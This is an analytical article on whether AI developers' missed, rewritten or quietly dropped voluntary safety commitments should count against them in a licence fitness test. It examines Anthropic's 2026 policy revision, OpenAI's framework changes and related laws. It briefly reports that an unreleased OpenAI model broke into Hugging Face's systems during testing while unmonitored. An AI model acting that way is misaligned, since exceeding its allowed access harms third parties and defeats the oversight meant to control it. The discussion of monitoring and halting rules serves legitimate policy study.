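# Broken voluntary safety commitments as evidence that an AI developer is unfit for a licence

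## Voluntary safety commitments, licences and tests of fitness

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many public promises about safety that no law required. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to protect them from theft, and to stop work on a model that they cannot make safe. They have kept some of these voluntary commitments and missed, rewritten or dropped others.

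Suppose a government requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. A company applies, and the licensing authority finds that two years earlier the company published a safety policy, then released a model without running a test that the policy called for. The authority has to decide whether this makes the company unfit to hold a licence.

No authority has yet had to decide whether broken voluntary safety commitments make an AI developer unfit for a licence. As of December 2026, no American or EU law requires a developer to hold a licence for a frontier model. But the evidence a licensing authority would consider already exists, and lawmakers have made some of the voluntary commitments legal duties.

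### Three layers of commitment

The oldest layer is American. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. They undertook to:

- test models before release, with outsiders taking part
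- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need in order to copy a model
- let outsiders report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- do research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with large social problems

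Most of the commitments are too general for anyone to prove that a company broke them. For example, a company that spends any money on security has arguably kept a promise to invest in it. The commitments also had no fixed end date. The companies said they intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, which leaves room to argue about whether and when they lapsed.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, are more specific. Sixteen organisations signed initially. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. AGORA,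 an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text repeats the eight White House items almost unchanged as a list of best practices, and adds a threshold, which is a level of risk that the company itself declares intolerable unless safeguards reduce it.

The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to set risk thresholds, to explain how safeguards would keep risk below them, and to describe what they would do if a model reached one. Their key commitment was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy setting all this out, by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

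Two other passages affect how the Seoul text can be used as evidence. One allows companies to change their approaches as the science changes, provided that they tell the public and give reasons. A change of policy is therefore not automatically a broken promise, though an unannounced change is hard to reconcile with the text. The other leaves companies to assess whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, so an outsider who thinks a company exceeded the threshold is disputing the company's judgment as well as its conduct.

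The companies' safety frameworks are their most detailed commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Several others, including Meta and xAI, published theirs around the French deadline. A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests suggest that a model could substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon, the company will put certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Because such rules specify a test, a trigger and a response, an outsider can sometimes show that a step is missing. Most of the serious allegations of breach concern these frameworks, and researchers mainly look at them when they score companies on their commitments. However, each company wrote its framework alone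 and can change it without outside approval.

### How some promises became law

California changed the status of these documents most directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute in full. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident involving a model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

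The words "comply with" matter most here. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards, but developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The legislature therefore left each company to write most of its own rules and made it unlawful to ignore them. A company with an ambitious framework has heavier legal duties than one with a thin framework.

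Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, but amendments listed in a California Legislature analysis reduced it to $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, and 0.002% for a company with revenues of $50 billion. SB 53 does not give the Attorney General power to suspend a developer or keep it out of the market. If licensing is ever introduced, the effect of an official finding of violation on a company's licence could easily cost it more than the fine.

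SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This gives a future authority separate evidence about a developer's candour. Disputes under SB 53 have already begun.

An example shows how much the date matters. Take a large developer whose framework promises an outside evaluation before every major release, and suppose the developer skips one:

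- In October 2025 it has broken a promise and, as far as SB 53 goes, no law.
- In February 2026 the same omission, under the same sentence of the same document, is a violation of California law.
- If the developer has already removed the sentence by then, the omission violates nothing, though the developer must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

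A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million has no duty under SB 53 to write a framework, so it could skip the evaluation in any year. A company can also keep its voluntary commitments separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, so departing from that policy does not automatically violate SB 53.

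The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred releases of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that moved it towards California's approach, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three states' laws together as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the state laws have much in common. For instance, they tie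 catastrophic risk to a single incident and use revenue only to identify "large" developers.

The European route is less direct. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties to assess and reduce risk for the most powerful ones. One way to meet these duties is to follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework, follow it and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

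A signatory that ignores its framework does not automatically break the AI Act, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

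Two companies that did the same thing could have different legal records. When officials find a broken commitment in a company's past, they will therefore need to know what the document said at the time, whether the company was large enough for a law to apply, and in which jurisdictions.

### Licences and tests of fitness

A licence is permission, given in advance, to do something that is unlawful without it. The authority that grants licences can usually refuse one, attach conditions to it, suspend it or take it away. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state waits for a violation and then sues for money.

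Some licences apply mainly to a product. A drug regulator, for example, approves a medicine after reviewing trials of it. The AI equivalent would test whether a model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release. Other licences, such as banking licences, apply mainly to whoever carries out the activity. For these, the authority uses a fitness test, often called a "fit and proper" test, to judge whether the applicant can be trusted with the activity. It may consider competence, finances, honesty with officials and past conduct. Industries differ considerably in how they weigh past conduct.

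The two tests can give different results, because a careless company may submit a harmless model and a scrupulous one may submit a model that turns out to be dangerous. An authority that can test the model still has reason to judge the company, since tests of AI models depend heavily on the developer. Its staff run many of the evaluations and know which results they left out. They can modify the model after release, and they may use stronger models inside the company that no outsider has seen. Even under SB 53, the state learns about the risks of internal use from summaries that the developers write themselves. The less an authority can check, the more it has to rely on the applicant's word, and a record of broken promises is direct evidence about how reliable that word is.

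The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and calls for verifiable evidence. If regulators could get such evidence, a company's character would matter less, but they probably still couldn't ignore it, because the company would have to carry out the safeguards in future.

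Testing a company's fitness also differs from punishing it. An authority fines a company for a proven violation, and the size of the fine should fit the wrong. When it tests fitness, it judges how the company is likely to behave in future and uses past conduct only as evidence. It might therefore give weight to conduct that broke no law, which is the only reason a purely voluntary commitment could count. It might also give little weight to a proven violation if the company has since replaced the people and systems responsible.

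The company may see little practical difference between being punished and being judged untrustworthy, because losing the right to release frontier models would hurt it far more than any fine in SB 53. So the usual concerns about punishment, such as fair notice and adequate proof, still apply even though the decision is formally about trust.

### Where AI licensing stands in December 2026

Licensing was once a fairly mainstream idea. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Its conditions covered what a developer would have to maintain, such as risk management, testing before deployment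 and incident reporting, but not the developer's history. By CSIS's account, the politics then turned against regulation, and a consensus is now forming around the milder idea of having developers write and publish safety frameworks.

Campaigners continued to argue for licensing. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues proposed that governments license AI development above set amounts of computing power. Such a threshold determines which developers need a licence, but not whether they should be given one.

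In the United States, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch, Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

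Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, nevertheless calls this a de facto licensing system. The label fits if companies in practice wait for government approval before they release anything. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they do, because when Conner wrote in October, the administration had not published the framework that governs the reviews, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. The public also could not know whether reviewers take a company's record into account, and if they do, they are applying a fitness test that applicants cannot read.

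Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has gone furthest, though it is still only a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it is pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It grew out of a nearly 300-page draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*).

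The registration requirement in the July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles a licence but **has no criterion about the developer's past conduct**. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. The closest thing to history in it is a list of anyone who held 5% or more of a private company in the past five years. The registration provisions give officials no ground for turning a developer away, so even a terrible safety record would not prevent registration.

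The bill would license the auditors of AI developers rather than the developers themselves. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate, and these organisations would need a licence from the Commerce Department. An applicant has to submit a plan of how it will work, and the department must revoke the licence if the organisation later fails to follow its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. So the drafters were willing to revoke a licence because its holder broke commitments it had written itself, but they applied this rule only to the auditors.

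Under the July text, a developer that departs from its own framework could also owe up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a month's breach could cost $30 million. The developer would also have to pay for an annual independent audit of whether it follows its framework, and publish a redacted report that describes material deviations and the reasons for them. Those reports would be much better evidence for a fitness test than anything available now. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so a history of broken commitments would not be enough. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the limits at 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew only on a fresh finding.

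The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reports that none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws, and that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. However, the approval would be for the model, which makes it a product test. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. No reported term of either proposal would test the applicant's past conduct.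 The same is true of a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described before any text was public. That bill would give developers a duty of care and let the government block models it judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court.

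## When changing a safety policy counts as breaking a commitment

Many of the disputed episodes in developers' records involve a company rewriting or reinterpreting a commitment rather than simply ignoring it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the rule that it would stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. The company described this as a revision of a living document, while critics called it a broken promise. Whether it counts as a breach depends on what kind of change it was and what Anthropic had originally promised.

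### Five things a company can do with a commitment

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a certain test on every new model before release. The company might:

1. **miss the commitment**, by releasing a new model without the test while the rule is in force
2. **evade it through a narrow reading**, by releasing an upgraded model untested and arguing that an upgrade is not a "new model"
3. **announce a revision**, by telling the public that it is dropping the rule and releasing untested models only afterwards
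4. **remove the rule quietly**, by publishing a version without it and not mentioning the change
5. **use an escape clause**, by skipping the test in an emergency that the framework already listed as an exception

A company breaches a commitment when it fails to meet it, but not when it uses an escape clause and meets the clause's conditions. Most arguments are about cases that fall between these two.

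A company has missed a commitment if no fair reading of its policy, as worded at the time, shows that it complied. An admission usually settles the question. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed several shortfalls, which it still publishes in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were small missed commitments, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. It had also replaced a test named in the policy with one it thought better. It conceded only that an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first, so whether this was a missed commitment depends on how that passage is interpreted.

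Some rules are ambiguous, so a narrow reading isn't always an evasion. It helps to ask how the company would have explained the rule on the day it published it. The reading is probably sincere if the company had already explained the rule that way, but looks like an excuse if it appeared only once the rule became inconvenient. OpenAI and its critics disagree about a question of this kind concerning its model GPT-5.3-Codex.

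Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard shows how changing a policy's text differs from reading it narrowly. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes protection against theft of the model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about whether the standard had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Previously the footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. If Anthropic had left the footnote alone and met only the lower bar, critics could have accused it of reading the standard narrowly. Because it changed the text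 and logged the change, this was an announced revision. The timing reflected poorly on Anthropic, which activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

A revision covers only what a company does afterwards, so a company that departs from a commitment before amending it has missed that commitment, however openly it amends. Checking which came first can require tedious work with old versions of the policy. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once wrote that the company had committed to develop the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it described the levels above ASL-3 as largely undefined. Anthropic missed this commitment only if it was still in force in May 2025, and by then the company had replaced its original policy several times.

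The company also has to announce a revision clearly enough that someone who reads only the announcement and change log should be able to learn that the duty is gone. Posting the new version isn't enough, because few people will compare two long documents line by line to find a missing sentence. Removing the duty without saying so may itself be a breach, since the Seoul commitments and SB 53 both call for companies to disclose changes.

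Finally, an escape clause must be in the public text before the company needs it. An exception that the company adds during an emergency is a revision. A company that relies on an existing exception without meeting its conditions has failed to meet the commitment.

### What makes a statement a promise

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promising suggests that a company can announce a revision openly and still break a promise. This classification doesn't settle that question.

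In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon explains promises by the expectations that people knowingly create. Nobody has to use the word "promise". One person, A, owes it to another, B, to do something when:

- A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do it unless B agrees otherwise
- A knows that B wants to be assured of this
- A aims to give that assurance, and has good reason to think that B now has it
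- A and B both know all of this about each other

A must then do it, unless B releases A or A has some special justification.

Scanlon also describes a weaker duty. Someone who intentionally or carelessly leads others to count on something must take reasonable steps to keep them from losing significantly by relying on it. A timely warning can satisfy this duty but can't fulfil a promise, because the person who received the promise wanted assurance that the thing would happen.

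Suppose a researcher turns down another job to join an AI developer because its staff have assured her that it will stop training if its safeguards fall behind. Two years later, the company gives a month's notice that it is dropping the rule. She can resign before the company does anything the old rule forbade, but she can't get the other job back. The company has met its duty if it owed her only a warning, but if it made her a promise, it has broken its word, though less badly than if it had hidden the change.

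The opposing view is that when a company reserves the right to amend its policy, it promises only to follow the current version, and perhaps to use the stated procedure for amendments. This view has a lot of merit. Readers can see that the policy may change. Companies write these policies years before the risks appear, so some rules will turn out to be mistaken, and the Seoul text expressly allows changes that companies explain.

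Taken strictly, though, this view makes the promise nearly empty, because a company could comply with any rule by deleting it the day before it would have applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version only "prior to or on its effective date", so the notice could be less than a day. Changing a policy does bring other difficulties, such as embarrassment and internal argument, and Karnofsky says it took a year of effort to get the 2026 changes through. But those difficulties arise because people treat the policy as more than a statement of current practice, and on this view they weren't entitled to do so.

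The two views can be partly reconciled, because people who rely on a safety policy know that the company has the right to amend it. Their reasonable expectations depend on what the company led them to think that right was for. If they were told that tests would change as the science improved, they have no complaint when the tests change. They have a better complaint if the company uses the right to drop its central rule because following it has become too costly. An authority would therefore have to look at both the policy's text and how the company's representatives described it.

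### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it said in the change log that it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

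The 2024 rewrite allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements in response to a competitor's conduct, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The exception applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

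Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding safety standards are now mostly in the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It must still delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

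- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It must then delay until it matches their safeguards.

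The 2024 text required Anthropic to keep its safeguards if it was unsure what its competitors were doing, but the 2026 text allows it to go ahead despite that uncertainty. Anthropic will probably be unsure most of the time, since it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Under the five categories, this was an announced revision. Anthropic published the new text, a change log and a long explanation on the day the new text took effect. It did not use the 2024 exception, because it did not claim that a rival had met the conditions. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, had "not yet arisen". Nor did it choose a narrow reading. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that it could have defined its higher safety levels in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would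 have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards. On the last point, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

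Karnofsky defends the change in more detail, arguing that the policy was always open to revision and always contained language about loosening key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He helped develop the general idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. METR's introduction to the idea suggested that companies include an exception for cases where competitors are reckless.

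He also thinks the old design was bad. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He doesn't think such a pause would have made the world safer if competitors carried on, and he argues that the prospect of one was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. He considered keeping the old rule until Anthropic had to invoke the exception. But he thought the company would then be following two incompatible plans, and that a change at the last moment would encourage other developers to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

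Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He accepts that the written policy always allowed revision, but says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He therefore calls the change a meaningful breaking of a promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that people relied on the promise. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but thinks it should still lose trust.

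The two sides partly agree about the decision. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the company made the promise, benefited from it and now wants to treat it as a first draft.

The evidence that Anthropic created this expectation has weaknesses. Habryka's accounts of his conversations rest on his own recollections, and he is a long-standing critic. His main written evidence is an exchange in which Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. This proves less than it first appears to, because Hubinger was answering a complaint that the policy didn't make those conditions clear. He has since said that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change.

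The better evidence comes from two Anthropic employees. Karnofsky writes that readers could easily get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas wrote that much of the 2023 text, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Both men support the new policy, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

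Anthropic's own account also counts against the idea that the old rule was always conditional. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description makes the commitment sound firmer than the 2024 exception allowed, and Anthropic wrote it while explaining why it was giving the commitment up.

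There is less evidence that people relied on the commitments. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that Anthropic and its staff had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment and thought staff had probably sometimes used it to dismiss critics, but questioned whether it had made regulation less likely. Recruits therefore seem to have the best claim that they relied on a promise. The general public's claim is weaker, and it's unclear who could release Anthropic from a promise to the public.

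If Anthropic promised only to follow whatever policy was current, it broke no promise in February 2026. On Scanlon's view it probably did break a promise to some people, unless Karnofsky's reasons amount to a special justification. They might, if the old rule would have required a long pause that made nobody safer. But Habryka had been telling Anthropic staff for some time that the company could not meet its higher security standard, and they dismissed the warning. A justification is less persuasive when the promisor could have foreseen the difficulty. An authority could fairly record the episode as an announced revision and note separately that staff had oversold the rule.

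### Whether the conduct went with the promise

A company that drops a promise to pause can still pause. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its policy to state that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company could turn out to be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think he can describe those circumstances in advance well enough to commit to pausing in them. He doubts that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this one.

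Version 3.0 left existing safeguards in place, and in it Anthropic committed to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals from its new public roadmap of safety work by launching research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which its board consults on changes to the policy, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

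A company can give up a promise to pause and still continue much of its other safety work. But none of these steps required Anthropic to hold back a model, which is what the old promise was about. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to press on almost regardless, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

Even a pause that hurt Anthropic's business wouldn't be the same as a kept promise, because Anthropic could end it at will. Outsiders could have planned around the old rule if they believed it, and they could have shown that Anthropic broke it, which they couldn't do with a pause Anthropic chose for itself. Such a pause would be relevant to a fitness test as evidence of how the company behaves. But it wouldn't cancel the February revision, which is evidence of how long the company's assurances last when keeping them would hurt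 its business.

### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness Framework illustrate several of the categories. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing only those whose risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two main thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

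The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI announced this clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the next day. Adding the clause was therefore an announced revision. If OpenAI ever relies on it and meets the conditions, it will be using an escape clause.

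Competitor clauses vary a good deal, and the details determine how easily a company could misuse one:

| Text | What has to happen | What follows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | The company thinks rivals pose unacceptable risk and has exhausted other ways to stop them | It may keep scaling | It tells staff, its board and governments that its own scaling is no longer safe |
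| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | It may lower its safeguards | It acknowledges the overall risk and presses Washington to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards for that type of risk | Overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, OpenAI admits the change, and it stays more protective than the rival |
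| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads, or strong evidence that its rivals are safe | It must delay | The duty ends if it loses its lead, or once it matches its rivals |

OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it applies only after a rival has acted and requires OpenAI to stay more protective than that rival. The second requirement may not constrain OpenAI much, since a company can easily be more protective than a competitor with almost no safeguards. But an outsider could at least check whether OpenAI had made the public admission that the clause requires.

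The April 2025 revision also contains a plausible example of quiet removal. In the 2023 version, OpenAI said it would run its evaluations on base models and on models fine-tuned for the particular misuse being tested. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task, can bring out dangerous abilities that an ordinary test misses. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says that testing should depend on the access it expects outsiders to have, and gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI has therefore dropped the old commitment, or at least made it optional, for models whose weights it keeps private.

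Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out at the time that the company's list of changes omitted that a fixed commitment to test fine-tuned models had become conditional. The documents support him. In the relevant entry of the change log, OpenAI says only that it is providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's capabilities, and that it will consider a range of techniques.

The change may have made little difference to safety. OpenAI still committed to testing versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests, which may require a separately trained model. It also treats offering fine-tuning to customers as a change that can require a new assessment. But a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune them regardless of the access OpenAI had planned to give. So this looks like a real but moderate weakening that the company did not disclose clearly, and whoever wrote the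 log may not have noticed it.

By contrast, OpenAI openly stopped tracking dangerous persuasiveness as a risk category in the same revision. The change log says that it will now handle persuasion through other policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing, but that is a disagreement about policy, since OpenAI disclosed the change. An authority that cared only about candour would count the small omission about fine-tuning against OpenAI and ignore this much larger change.

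Judging OpenAI by its framework is also difficult because the company left itself a lot of discretion. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can reject them. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If they are right, OpenAI could do very little and still comply, so a clean record would show little about the company's fitness for a licence.

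However, one rule in the 2025 version is fairly firm. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not specified these safeguards when it published the framework. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

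In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in an upcoming model, Astra. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

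On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also introduced monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

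These measures added safeguards, and OpenAI said the new approach would extend beyond the existing framework, although a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to apply. The announcement didn't loosen the rule about halting. Announcing a future revision didn't change the text either, so the April 2025 rule remained in force until OpenAI replaced it.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed that rule. In the same post, it reported that many Astra workloads remained paused but some training and evaluation was continuing under its strictest security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's framework.

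OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only when it reached that conclusion, or that it had already specified adequate safeguards by then. A critic could reply that the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that are only forecast to reach the threshold, and that a rule about halting is worth little if training can continue while the company decides. To determine whether OpenAI missed the commitment, read it narrowly or complied fully, an authority would need the company's internal records of when it specified the Critical safeguards and what training it ran before then.

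## Alleged breaches by OpenAI, Google and xAI

Critics accuse OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking safety commitments that were still in force. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have ruled on any of the cases below, though California had sued OpenAI over a related incident. An authority judging whether these companies are fit for a licence would have to compare the wording of each commitment with what the company did.

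Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself an AI industry watchdog. It logs changes to safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its descriptions of the commitments need checking against the companies' own documents where possible.

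### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

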